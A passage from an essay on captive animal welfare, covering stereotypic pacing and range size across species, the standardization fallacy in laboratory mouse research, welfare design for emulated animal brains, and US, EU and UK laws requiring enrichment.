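The ratio also predicted deaths among young animals, but less reliably. With polar bears excluded, the ratio explained about 16% of the variation, and the result would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

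### Parrots, hoofed animals and primates

Stereotypies have also been linked to traits other than roaming. In 2021 Emma Mellor and colleagues, again including Mason, analysed stereotypies in 1,378 pet parrots of 50 species. Species with large brains for their body size were more prone to pacing and similar stereotypies. Species whose wild food takes a lot of handling, such as nuts and tough-cased seeds, were more likely to damage their feathers. The brain result fits the idea that intelligent animals suffer more from having nothing to do, but the study relied on owners' reports, and brain size may be correlated with other traits that matter more.

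Brain size did not predict pacing in carnivores, perhaps because it matters less to them or because about 17 species were too few to show an effect.

In hoofed animals, diet and mating system seem to be the main risk factors for stereotypies. In 2022, Lewis, Parker and colleagues combined data on 15,236 animals of 38 species. Stereotypies were most common in browsers, which eat leaves and twigs, and in species where both sexes mate with several partners. They were also more common where animals got only concentrated feed or did not always have food available. A giraffe that licks fences may therefore need branches much more than extra space.

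Primates look more like carnivores, but a different measure of ranging matters. In 2013 Pomerantz, Meiri and Terkel found that zoo primates tended to spend more time tracing routes if their species travels further each day in the wild, whatever the size of its range. This is almost the reverse of the result for carnivores, where daily distance had no effect of its own. Applying a rule from one group to another would therefore be unwise.

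### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales range widely and have large brains, so people often assume that they do badly in captivity. There are too few species for a comparison like Clubb and Mason's, and the evidence comes mainly from survival data.

In 2008 Clubb, Mason and colleagues reported that African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, compared with 56 years in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, excluding deaths caused by people. Asian elephants in zoos also died much younger than those working in Myanmar's timber industry. Zoos objected that the records went back to 1960, when elephant care was worse. That is fair for present-day zoos, but the gap is very large, and the timber elephants were also captive.

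Space may not be the main reason. In 2016 Matthew Holdgate and colleagues fitted elephants in North American zoos with GPS trackers and found that they walked an average of about 5.3 km a day. Elephants with more varied and less predictable feeding walked further, and those with more space at night walked slightly less. The researchers found no clear link between walking and other measures of welfare.

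The evidence on killer whales is even more contested. In 2015 Todd Robeck of SeaWorld and colleagues reported that the company's killer whales lived about as long as wild ones. The same year John Jett and Jeffrey Ventre, both former SeaWorld trainers, reported that captive killer whales survived less well. The two papers covered different sets of animals and years, and both had authors with an obvious interest in the answer. Nor can we tell from survival figures, however accurate, whether a whale was bored.

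### A cage 280,000 times too small

Comparing an animal's cage with its natural range makes captivity look indefensible. Lahvis calculates that the natural range is 280,000 times the floor area of a standard cage for laboratory mice, 7 million times for rhesus macaques and 25 million times for Anubis baboons.

Legal minimum areas can do little to close this gap. If a government doubled the required floor area, the mouse's ratio would still be 140,000. With ratios this large, a cage is unlikely to offer anything like the choice of places that the animal's ancestors had.

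But the ratio is a poor measure of the animal's welfare. With roughly 100 cm² of floor per mouse, a ratio of 280,000 implies a range of about 2,800 m². House mice in a barn full of grain may use less than 10 m², which would reduce the ratio to about 1,000 without any change to the cage. Lahvis acknowledges that feral mice and rats often live close to people, where food is concentrated.

The ratio also ranks species badly. A giant panda's natural range is only 9,500 times as large as an 800 m² yard, so by this measure a panda kept in one should be far better off than the mouse. But mice breed readily in cages, while pandas are notoriously hard to breed in captivity.

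### How strong the comparisons are

All these studies are correlational. Zoos do not assign species to enclosures at random, and a species that is hard to keep may get unusual care. Kroshko's and Bandeli's groups both checked for differences in husbandry, but many of the original papers contained little information about it.

Bandeli and colleagues could calculate the ratio for only 19 of the species with route-tracing data, so a few unusual species can change the result. A species average can also hide large differences within the species. Miller and Machado (2026) write in *Is stereotypic behaviour in polar bears heterogenous in nature?* that polar bears' ranges vary from 19,400 to over 350,000 km² depending on the region.

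Published studies may exaggerate pacing as well. In Bandeli and colleagues' data, polar bears that route-traced did so for a median of 52% of the time. Faunalytics' *Individual and Environmental Factors Associated with Stereotypic Behavior (among Polar Bears)* summarises a survey of 55 bears in 20 zoos, which spent an average of 14% of the day on stereotypies. About 85% of those bears performed some stereotypy, so the average among them would be about 16%. Researchers probably write papers about the bears that pace most. If they do this more for some species than others, the comparison between species will be wrong too.

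The analyses also disagree about the coyote. It has a high ratio, so Bandeli and colleagues expect it to do well in captivity, but Kroshko and colleagues name it as a species at risk because it chases its prey over long distances. A survey of captive coyotes would be a cheap way to test the two predictions against each other.

Zoos have argued from the start that design matters more than area. When the 2003 study came out, the Associated Press quoted a reply that zoos give animals variety, including borders to patrol and structures to climb. The survey of 55 bears partly supports the zoos' argument, since bears with more enrichment, more companions and a view out of the enclosure paced less. Bandeli and colleagues say a 2019 study of carnivores at two San Diego facilities found a trend for wide-ranging species to pace more, but Miller, the study's lead author, now says it did not find the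 effect.

Miller and Machado also question whether a captive bear wants to roam at all. Wild polar bears travel because the sea ice and the seals move, and bears with a stable food supply stay in smaller areas. Over a year, Miller and Machado spent about 200 hours watching two bears at Brookfield Zoo, who mostly paced where they could look out for keepers. The male also traced circles, reportedly in spring near a window through which he could see the female. This second finding is doubtful because, according to the paper's own figures, he did most of his circling in a yard he did not use in spring.

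A bear that paces where the keepers appear may be waiting for food rather than trying to migrate. This explains where the bear paces, but it is a weaker explanation of why polar bears pace more than brown bears, which also have keepers.

### Distance and what it brings

Much of the evidence suggests that extra floor space does little by itself. Gerbils still dug stereotypically when given over four times the normal area, and mink showed no rise in cortisol when they lost an empty compartment. However, *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* reports that tigers in smaller enclosures tend to pace more. Larger enclosures usually have more cover, more varied ground and more to look at, so this doesn't show that the area was responsible. Bandeli and colleagues compared species, not enclosures, so they go too far when they say that more space in itself will not solve the problem.

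Ranging in the wild gives an animal several things, including a variety of places, that a designer could provide separately. In 2007 Clubb and Mason suggested providing several dens and more day-to-day change, as well as more space.

Distance also forces an animal to make decisions. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when a foraging animal should leave a place where food is running out. If $g(t)$ is the food it has gathered after time $t$, and $\tau$ is the time it takes to reach the next place, it does best to leave at the time $t^*$ when

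$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + \tau}$$

that is, when it is gaining food no faster than its average rate, including the journey. If $g(t)$ grows with the square root of time, the best stay is exactly as long as the journey. With berry patches 20 minutes apart, a bear would feed for 20 minutes and walk for 20, so it would have to decide when to leave about once every 40 minutes. A bowl that never runs out gives it no reason to leave at all, which is Miller and Machado's point about stable food. Whether captive animals miss making such decisions is still a guess, although it fits the carnivore results.

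A third benefit of distance is escape from others, which a wall can sometimes provide instead. Miller and Machado describe tigers that paced at a window where they could see their neighbours but not reach them. When the zoo blocked the view, the pacing fell significantly.

Some behaviour does need distance. A cheetah running at 25 metres a second crosses a 50-metre paddock in two seconds. If long chases matter to cheetahs, as Kroshko and colleagues' result suggests, adding furniture to the paddock will not make up for a lack of room to run.

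### Space that costs almost nothing

Land is expensive for a zoo and a pile of branches is cheap, but in a virtual environment it is easier to add space than things to fill it. A programmer can make a flat plain a thousand times wider by changing one number, or make it endless by joining its edges, so that an animal walking off the eastern side reappears in the west. Hills, streams, changing food and other animals all take work to design and computing power to run.

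A standard that specified only square metres would therefore be very easy to meet and nearly worthless. An emulated polar bear on an endless white plain would have more room than any wild bear but no distinct places to visit. With no fence to pace along, it could walk in a straight line for hours, and an inspector might mistake this for healthy, natural ranging. Roaming entropy, the measure Freund's group used for mice, would not reveal the problem either, because the bear could score well by wandering evenly between identical patches of snow.

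It would be more useful to count the places that differ in what the animal can do there, and to check that it sometimes has a reason to move between them. Six modest sites with different food, shelter and company, far enough apart that moving takes some effort, would probably suit a roaming animal better than the plain. Food should run low and recover at different times at different sites, without the animal ever going hungry.

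The changes an animal makes in one place also have to last while it is elsewhere. Many games save computing power by deleting whatever the player cannot see and generating it again later. If the software did this to a place where an emulated fox had buried food, the fox would return to find the food gone, and remembering the place would be useless.

### Which species need the most caution

On this evidence, the riskiest carnivores to emulate would be those that move between parts of a large range, such as polar bears and wolves, and also giant pandas, despite their small ranges. Large-brained parrots also need particular care, though their priority is probably problems to solve and food to work for. Elephants and whales need care mainly because the evidence about them is so disputed and poor conditions may harm them greatly. Engineers should not choose any of these animals for an early emulation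 if they could answer the same question with a more sedentary species.

The laboratory mouse, which people will probably try to emulate much sooner, seems easier to provide with enough space. But these comparisons only rank species against one another, so an animal near the safe end may still need a good deal. Bandeli and colleagues cite the American mink as a sedentary species that can breed even on intensive farms. Yet mink push weighted doors to reach a pool and, in a plain cage, hurry to investigate a puff of air.

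## Uniform housing, reproducible experiments and the standardization fallacy

Even a sedentary animal seems to need more than a bare cage, yet laboratories, which depend on healthy animals, long provided little else. They did so partly because bare cages were cheap and easy to clean, but many researchers also thought that keeping every animal in the same bare cage made for better experiments. Someone running thousands of emulations might well think the same.

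### Why laboratories kept cages bare

Animals in an experiment differ from one another, and these differences can hide the effect of a treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

animals in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread among individuals. Suppose a drug makes mice run 10 metres further in a test. If the standard deviation is 20 metres, the researcher needs 64 mice per group. If more uniform conditions cut it to 10 metres, 16 are enough. Uniformity would then spare 96 mice in a single experiment, so the argument for it is ethical as well as economic.

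*Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* gives two more reasons for uniformity. Uniformity prevents other differences between the groups from being mistaken for an effect of the treatment, and it should make results from different institutes easier to compare. Some researchers even recommended testing all the animals on one day where possible, according to *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy*.

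Standardization requires identical cages, not bare ones. A laboratory could put the same tunnel and nesting material in every cage. But bare cages are the easiest to make identical, and researchers worried that mice would use a tunnel in different ways and become less alike. *IntelliCage*, a 2024 history of an automated test system, adds that veterinary services tightened control over light, temperature, humidity, germs and human contact, which steadily reduced what the animals experienced.

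Researchers still worry about how enrichment affects their data. Of the 29 reviews that Ratuski and Weary compared, 14 named extra variability as a risk of enrichment, 13 named altered results, and 14 mentioned cost.

### Three laboratories, one protocol

In the 1990s, laboratories often got conflicting results from what was supposedly the same line of mutant mice. *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies* recounts that people expected stricter standardization to solve this. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested that expectation in *Genetics of mouse behavior* by running six behavioural tests at the same time in three North American laboratories. They used one mutant line and several inbred strains, whose mice are practically genetic copies of one another after many generations of brother-sister mating.

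The three laboratories matched their equipment, their protocols and much of the animals' care. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* mentions that the supplier shipped mice to all three on the same day and that the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves.

The strains differed in every test, as expected, but the laboratories differed too. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that, for body weight and several measures of activity and anxiety, the laboratory accounted for 16–33% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. This does not by itself invalidate comparisons between strains, because if every mouse is more active in one laboratory, the more active strain is still the more active one there. More seriously, the gap between strains also depended on the laboratory, most clearly in a maze that tests willingness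 to enter exposed places. Large genetic differences were generally reproducible, but small ones were much less so.

The three teams probably could not have done much better, because people barely notice some of what matters to a mouse. *Toward a Mouse Neuroethology in the Laboratory Environment* reports that mice kept in two styles of cage came to differ in behaviour and in the part of the brain that processes smells. Blocking a nostril eliminated the brain difference, so it was probably caused by the way air moved through the cages.

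In 2000 Hanno Würbel, who had earlier traced bar-gnawing in mice to their attempts to escape, argued that uniformity can make this problem worse. He used the term "standardization fallacy" for the belief that making experimental conditions more uniform makes results more reproducible elsewhere. For example, a sedative might calm frightened mice but have no effect on mice that are already calm. A laboratory that kept all its mice beside a noisy lift would find a strong effect, while one that kept all its mice in a quiet room would find none. Each could repeat its own result but not the other's. If both laboratories kept half their mice in each setting, both would find a moderate effect, and either could discover that it depended on noise.

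### How often a local effect looks general

A short calculation illustrates how misleading one uniform laboratory can be. Suppose a treatment's effect, measured in standard deviations among individual animals, averages zero over all laboratories but varies between them with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5. The treatment then helps in some laboratories and harms in others.

One laboratory tests the treatment on $n = 50$ animals and compares them with 50 untreated ones. Chance differences between the animals give the result a standard error of

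$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.2$$

The usual test calls a result significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 0.39 in either direction. If laboratories didn't matter, this would happen 5% of the time. But the result also includes the local effect, so its spread from one laboratory to another is

$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.54$$

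The threshold of 0.39 is only 0.73 of these larger standard deviations from zero. If results are normally distributed, about 47% of laboratories would report a significant effect of a treatment that has no effect on average.

More animals make this worse:

| Animals per group | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 47% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 94% |

Most of these results are correct in a sense, because the treatment really does have an effect on those mice in that building with that air flow, and a larger sample detects it more reliably. The error is reporting the effect as true of mice in general.

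One remedy is to raise the threshold for significance, and the other is to vary the conditions. Neri Kafkafi and colleagues proposed a version of the first in 2017, in which a single laboratory judges its result against the spread between laboratories as well as the spread between animals. In this example, the result would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.54 = 1.06 instead of 0.39. Few treatments have effects that large, and the method needs a good estimate of $\tau$, which researchers seldom have.

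### Whether enrichment makes results noisier

If enrichment made animals much less alike, laboratories would have to choose between improving welfare and using fewer animals. Wolfer and colleagues (2004), in *Laboratory animal welfare*, compared mice from barren and enriched cages in several laboratories. Enrichment did not increase the differences between individuals or the risk of conflicting results in repeat experiments.

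The laboratories had matched only the cages, the enrichment, the light cycle and the tests. Even so, differences between laboratories made up about 5% of the total variation, not much more than the 3% that came from repeating the experiment within a laboratory. Crabbe's study found much larger differences between laboratories, and nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

Later work mostly agrees with Wolfer's group about enrichment. Ratuski and Weary cite a meta-analysis of 281 rodent studies in which results were no more variable in complex housing than in conventional housing. They also cite an experiment by Bailoo and colleagues that found no consistent link between enrichment and variability, even with larger and more elaborate cages. One review they mention warns that variation may increase if the enrichment is unsuitable for the species or stresses the animals. Freund's genetically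 identical mice became less alike in their shared enclosure, but barren cages also produce differences, since some of the mice in them develop stereotypies and others don't. This may be why enrichment doesn't increase variation overall.

### Varying the conditions on purpose

The Scientist reported that in 2009 Würbel's group tested deliberate variation by regrouping animals from an earlier multi-laboratory study into imaginary experiments, some with uniform conditions and some with mixed ones. The mixed groups gave more consistent results. Critics objected that the analysis was retrospective and that real laboratories might find such mixing impractical. In response, the group ran four new repeats of one experiment in 2010 and found that varying just two conditions made the results almost perfectly reproducible.

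Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) then ran a harder test, reported in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*. Six European laboratories compared two inbred strains, using 384 female mice in all. Each laboratory ran the experiment twice. In the uniform version, every mouse was 12 weeks old and had tissue paper for a nest. In the varied version, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures, along with some tissue.

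Variation helped only a little. Across 29 measures of behaviour, strain differences were slightly more consistent between laboratories in the varied version (p = 0.049), but this improvement was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for each cage's position on the rack (p = 0.076). Some results reversed between laboratories. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice in the varied version explored a new object for much longer than C57BL/6 mice, while in Zürich they explored it for less time. Using two ages and two kinds of cage furniture evidently did not cover all the differences between these two laboratories.

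Using several real laboratories should work better, and Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated by how much. They began with 50 published experiments on cooling rodents after a stroke and treated the average reduction in the damaged area, 47.8%, as the true effect. They then ran 100,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one of the experiments at random, generated results for 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from its published figures, and calculated a 95% confidence interval.

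A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. When the computer drew all 24 animals from one laboratory, the interval contained the true effect 48% of the time. Drawing the same number of animals from two laboratories raised the figure to 73%, and drawing them from four raised it to 87%. Larger samples from a single laboratory did worse than small ones, because the interval narrowed around that laboratory's own effect. Estimates for twelve other treatments, for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, were also more accurate with more laboratories.

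Their data suggest that the worked example is plausible. In their 13 sets of studies, the median share of the variation in results that chance could not explain was 85%, close to the example's 86% (0.25 ÷ 0.29). Most experiments of this kind use far fewer than 50 animals per group, which increases chance variation, so the real effects may have varied even more than the example assumes.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because the published experiments differed in strain and sometimes in species, which would be kept the same in a planned study across four laboratories. Splitting a very small sample can also make a real effect easier to miss. With only 12 animals in total, three laboratories missed it 36% of the time, compared with 30% for one. Still, the study weakens the argument that uniformity saves animals. A small experiment that nobody can reproduce wastes all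 the animals in it, and other laboratories may use many more trying to settle the question.

Since then, researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes, with mixed results. In 2020 Vanessa von Kortzfleisch and colleagues split one experiment into several small batches run at different times, which improved reproducibility in about half of their comparisons between strains. In 2024 Würbel's group reported that using mice from different breeding sites did not make single-laboratory results more replicable.

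Yet the breeding site may matter in some cases. *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice* (2025) found that DBA/2 mice tended to spend more time awake and motionless than C57BL/6 mice, the opposite of an earlier result. Both studies used mice from the same company, but the earlier mice came from its North American breeding sites and the later ones from its French site. The studies also differed in other ways.

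Experiments on insects, the most likely animals for early emulations, can also fail to reproduce across laboratories. In 2025 Carolin Mundinger and colleagues had three laboratories carry out the same three insect experiments. The laboratories reproduced the overall statistical result in 83% of cases, but the size of the effect in only 66%.

### When enrichment changes the result

Enrichment may change the average result without changing the spread. According to the 3R Research Foundation Switzerland, the enriched mice in the 2004 study explored more and were less anxious, whatever their strain or laboratory. In *Environmental Enrichment Improves Vestibular Oculomotor Learning in Mice*, mice from a more complex environment were better at learning to adjust the eye movements that keep vision steady when the head turns. Even small changes in housing may have an effect. *Enriching the Housing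 of the Laboratory Rodent* describes rats kept in pairs in ordinary cages, whose neuronal branching fell between that of isolated rats and that of enriched rats.

A laboratory with twenty years of data from bare cages therefore has reason to hesitate to enrich them, since its new results may not be comparable with its old ones. It could run both kinds of cage side by side for a while and measure the difference. The old results are also a doubtful standard, because conventional cages worsen illness in rodents and shorten their lives. Lahvis argues that such animals cannot serve as healthy controls. A drug that seems to work in them may partly be treating the effects of the cage.

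Some researchers still think better standardization will make results reproducible. *Measuring Behavior in the Home Cage* describes automated cages that record mice without anyone handling them. When laboratories in Aberdeen and Utrecht used these cages under matched conditions, two strains differed consistently in activity. Removing the experimenter may well eliminate an important source of noise. But the comparison involved only two laboratories, and large differences between strains also tended to hold across laboratories in Crabbe's study.

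Uniform conditions also suit some questions better. A researcher who wants to know whether blocking one receptor can change a behaviour at all may reasonably start with the most sensitive experiment available and test later how widely the result holds.

### Ten thousand copies of one mouse

Emulation would allow more uniformity than any animal laboratory can achieve. A researcher could save one emulated mouse, make 10,000 copies, put each in an identical empty room and give half of them a simulated drug. Another laboratory could download the files and get the same result, to the last decimal place if the software contained no randomness. The experiment would be perfectly reproducible, but researchers would learn almost nothing from it about other mice.

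With the figures from the worked example, 5,000 copies per group would give a significant result 94% of the time for a drug with no average effect. The real figure would probably be higher, because the copies share one animal's peculiarities as well as one room, and they would differ from each other less than real mice do, so even a trivial local effect would stand out. Without any randomness, all the copies in a group would give the same result and would amount to a single observation. *On the incongruity between developmental plasticity and methodological rigidity* makes a related point about inbred mice, which are nearly genetic copies but still behaved differently in Crabbe's three laboratories.

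What the researcher needs is more settings, where a setting is one animal's snapshot in one virtual environment. If $k$ is the number of settings and $n$ is the total number of emulations in each group, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{2}{n}}$$

More copies shrink only the second term. With 10,000 emulations, half of them treated, and $\tau$ still at 0.5, the errors are:

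| Different settings | Emulations in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.025 |

In a single setting the error cannot fall below 0.5, however many copies the researcher runs. Nine pairs of real mice, each pair from a different laboratory, would also give an error of √((0.25 + 2) ÷ 9) = 0.5. In the varied experiment, the researcher also has to compare the average effect with its spread across settings. Pooling all 10,000 emulations as if they were independent would bring the false positives back.

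The settings have to differ in ways that matter to the animal. A hundred rooms that differ only in their wallpaper would count as one setting, and so would a hundred snapshots of the same mouse taken a minute apart. Adding different animals is expensive because each needs its own brain scan. But if half the variation in the effect (half of $\tau^2$) comes from the animal and half from its surroundings, testing one snapshot in 100 varied environments would still leave an error of about 0.36. The map behind Eon's fly comes from a single female and the complete male map from a single male, so for now a modeller can vary a fly's surroundings much more easily than the fly itself.

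One great advantage of copies is that the same snapshot can go through an experiment twice, once with the drug and once without, which no real mouse can do. Comparing the two runs shows very precisely what the drug does to that mouse in that room. A good design would repeat such pairs across many snapshots and environments.

A researcher could, however, meet the statistical need for variation with a hundred kinds of empty room. A welfare standard would therefore have to set a minimum level of enrichment and let researchers vary the surroundings above it, much as every cage in the 2011 experiment contained at least some nesting material. The evidence does undercut the claim that good science needs barren surroundings, so a researcher seeking an exemption from such a standard would need a more specific reason than reproducibility.

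Saving computing power would remain a reason to use an empty room. Each copy acts differently, so its surroundings must be simulated separately, and an empty room takes less computing power than a garden. For research, though, the empty room may not save computing power overall. In the example, 1,000 emulations spread over 100 settings would have an error of 0.08, about a sixth of the error from 10,000 copies in one room. Even if each emulation in a rich environment took ten times as much computing power as one in the empty room, brain included, the experiment could use the same total. It would also put a tenth as many emulations through the procedure. But somebody would have to scan the animals and design the environments, and an operator who wanted 10,000 copies for work rather than research would have no statistical reason to give them anything better than the empty room.

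## How enrichment became a legal requirement

An operator with no scientific reason to furnish an empty room might still do it if the law required it. American laboratories have had to enrich their monkeys' surroundings since 1991, and European laboratories have had to do the same for nearly all their animals since 2013. Throughout, lawmakers have argued about whether to prescribe what goes into a cage or only the required outcome.

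### An American law about monkeys' minds

In December 1985 Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law on animals in laboratories and zoos. The amendment told the Secretary of Agriculture to set rules for exercising dogs and minimum requirements for "a physical environment adequate to promote the psychological well-being of primates". The Act doesn't define psychological well-being. Judging by a passage quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000), the committee that settled the wording had the fairly modest aim of providing enough space, with exercise devices that suit the animals' instincts and habits.

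Enrichment was already an old idea when it became a legal requirement. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cite the primatologist Robert Yerkes, who wrote in 1925 about giving captive primates opportunities for work and play.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took more than five years to turn the enrichment requirement into rules. The rules had to cover over 240 species of non-human primate, from marmosets that weigh less than half a pound to gorillas that weigh 500. USDA published a proposal in 1989, received 10,686 comments, rewrote the proposal in 1990 and received another 11,932. It issued the final regulation, *Animal Welfare; Standards* (1991), in February 1991 and gave facilities until August to comply.

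Much of the argument was about the form of the rules. An input standard specifies what a facility must provide, such as a cage of a certain size. An outcome standard specifies the condition the animal must be in and lets the facility decide how to achieve it. American officials call these engineering and performance standards. Many scientists told USDA that fixed rules would suit some facilities badly, go out of date and lack scientific support. Critics of flexible rules thought they would create loopholes, and some members of Congress wrote to the White House budget office to urge specific standards. USDA settled on what it called a "practical and enforceable blend".

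USDA conceded most on social housing. The 1989 proposal would have required facilities to house primates in pairs or groups whenever possible, because scientists regarded isolation as psychologically damaging to social animals. The American Psychological Association pointed out that some species live in troops of 100 or more and others almost alone. The University of Chicago warned of fights and disease in group cages. The final regulation only requires facilities to plan for the social needs of species that live in groups, with exceptions for animals that are aggressive, ill or incompatible. USDA still thought group housing was generally better for primates than living alone.

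The result is section 3.81 of title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each facility must write and follow a plan for "environment enhancement", in line with accepted professional standards and the directions of its own veterinarian. The facility must enrich the cages but can choose how, and the regulation gives examples such as perches, swings, mirrors and food that takes work to get. The regulation also sets some firm limits. For instance, a monkey that has to spend more than 12 hours in a restraining device must get at least one continuous hour of free movement a day, unless the approved research requires otherwise.

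### Three decades of lawsuits

The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation, argued that a plan written by the laboratory and approved by its own vet was not a minimum requirement. A federal judge agreed in 1993. According to a later account by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an appeal court set aside the ruling in 1994 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue.

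The campaigners found a better plaintiff in Marc Jurnove, who regularly visited a zoo on Long Island and was upset to see primates living alone there. The judge ruled against USDA again in 1996, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 2000 and upheld the regulation. It counted the cage sizes and limits on restraint as fixed rules, and accepted that USDA had to regulate "on the borders of the unknown" when the evidence about group housing conflicted.

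The court was right that these rules were enforceable, but it was less convincing in also counting the duty to enrich as a fixed rule, since a facility might comply by hanging up a mirror. The decision relied partly on a doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so courts might review a new agency rule on primates more strictly, although earlier decisions still stand.

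In its *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999), USDA tried to clarify what a plan should contain. The draft drew 244 responses. When campaigners sued in 2003, the government replied that the policy was only advisory, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Lawsuit seeks stronger protections for primates* (2003).

In 2014 animal protection groups petitioned USDA for stronger rules. USDA refused, and the groups sued in 2020. *Federal Judge Rules USDA Acted Unlawfully in Denying Petition* (2023), by the Animal Legal Defense Fund, one of the petitioners, reports that a judge found the refusal unlawful and sent the matter back to USDA. In a 2025 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, the opening paragraph of section 3.81, *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being*, still had its 1991 wording.

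### Rats, mice and the Guide

Most of the research on enrichment used rats and mice, but the Animal Welfare Act does not protect the ones in laboratories. USDA left them out of its regulations in the early 1970s. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating them, and research organisations objected. Congress ended the dispute in 2002 by changing the Act's definition of "animal" to exclude birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* when they are bred for research.

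The exclusion is based on taxonomy rather than on what the animals need. The Act covers the deer mice in Lewis's experiments, which belong to a different genus, as well as gerbils and voles. But the 1985 duty on psychological well-being applies only to primates, so coverage does not entitle these rodents to enrichment, and adding laboratory mice to the Act would not by itself have entitled them to it either. In 2023 USDA extended the idea of an enrichment plan to birds, except those bred for research.

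Laboratory mice get some protection through research funding instead. Institutions that take money from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must follow the National Academies' *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*. The current eighth edition, published in 2011, recommends enrichment for all laboratory animals and treats outcome standards as essential. *New Animal Care Guide Leaves Details To Scientists' Discretion*, by the journalist Finn, reported that the seventh edition had already moved in this direction.

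Work on a ninth edition of the Guide is moving slowly. A standing committee held 25 listening sessions over two and a half years and a workshop in April 2024. According to the National Academies' undated announcement, *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, a new committee will revise the Guide and publish the chapters online in phases. The announcement lists that committee as still "in formation".

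### Choice and control in European law

European governments began with guidelines and later made them binding. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and has more members, had a 1986 convention on laboratory animals with an appendix on housing. In 2006 its members revised the appendix to give much more weight to enrichment and company. A year later, the European Commission's *Guidelines for accommodation and care of animals* (2007) recommended similar rules to EU governments, but these were still only advice. The Commission then included a housing annex in its 2008 proposal for a new law, which became the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010).

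The directive covers live vertebrates, including rats and mice, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Its Annex III requires:

- "space of sufficient complexity to allow expression of a wide range of normal behaviour"
- "a degree of control and choice over their environment to reduce stress-induced behaviour"
- enrichment that extends what the animals can do, including exercise, foraging, and manipulative and cognitive activities, as appropriate to the species
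- regular review and updating of the enrichment

Laboratories must also provide bedding or sleeping structures and house social animals in stable groups.

The requirement for control went beyond the evidence at the time, since few experiments had tested control without electric shocks. The lawmakers also did not define "a degree" of control, so it is hard to say how little would break the rule.

Hobbiesiefken and colleagues call the wording on complexity vague and say that laboratories tend to read it as a minimum. For mice, that minimum is usually bedding, nesting material and a shelter. Twenty years earlier, nesting material and a shelter would have counted as enrichment.

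Governments may allow exemptions from the housing rules for "scientific, animal-welfare or animal-health reasons". For example, a vet could keep an injured mouse alone, and a researcher could apply to study rats in bare cages. Officials who evaluate a research project must assess the justification for any exemption it requests. Officials must also inspect at least a third of laboratories each year, and those with primates every year. Some visits must be unannounced.

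### Licences for zoos

Enrichment entered European zoo law as a way of protecting wildlife. The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/22/EC* (1999) aims to conserve biodiversity, and its list of conservation measures includes "species specific enrichment of the enclosures". A zoo needs a licence, and if it keeps breaking the licence conditions, the authorities must close all or part of it within two years.

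Britain has licensed zoos since the Zoo Licensing Act 1981. Ministers specify the standards, and local councils can make any of them a condition of a zoo's licence. A zoo that ignores such a condition may eventually have to close. The newest version is *Standards of modern zoo practice for Great Britain* (2025), which Defra, the environment department, published with the Scottish and Welsh governments. It comes into force on 24 May 2027. Until then, zoos in England and Scotland follow rules from 2012.

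The new standards follow the research unusually closely. Zoos must give every animal a documented enrichment programme with goals and check whether it works. An animal that needs both indoor and outdoor space must be free to move between them, except in specified cases such as cleaning or bad weather. Keepers must record stereotypies and their suspected causes, and try to reduce the triggers. The standards warn against simply blocking a pacing animal's route, since the pacing may help it cope, and they acknowledge that an established habit may never disappear.

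The zoo standards also cover invertebrates, so a stick insect in a zoo is entitled to an enrichment programme. British law gives no such protection to fruit flies in laboratories.

American zoos have no equivalent national licence. Section 3.81 applies to their primates, but federal rules do not require enrichment for polar bears. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums requires its accredited members to follow a written enrichment programme, but fewer than one in ten licensed American animal exhibitors are accredited. Accreditation is voluntary, so a zoo that lost it for neglecting its bears could stay open.

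### A cage size and its footnote

The European Union's table of cage sizes for mice contains a rule of each kind. A mouse heavier than 30 g must have at least 100 cm² of floor, in a cage with a floor of at least 330 cm², slightly more than half a sheet of A4 paper. This is an input standard. Different inspectors can check it with a ruler and get the same result.

A roomy but dull cage can pass an inspection. Hobbiesiefken's conventionally housed mice had nesting material, a shelter and, going by the cage dimensions in the paper, more than four times the required floor area. Their cages would have passed, but the mice did worse than those in enriched cages.

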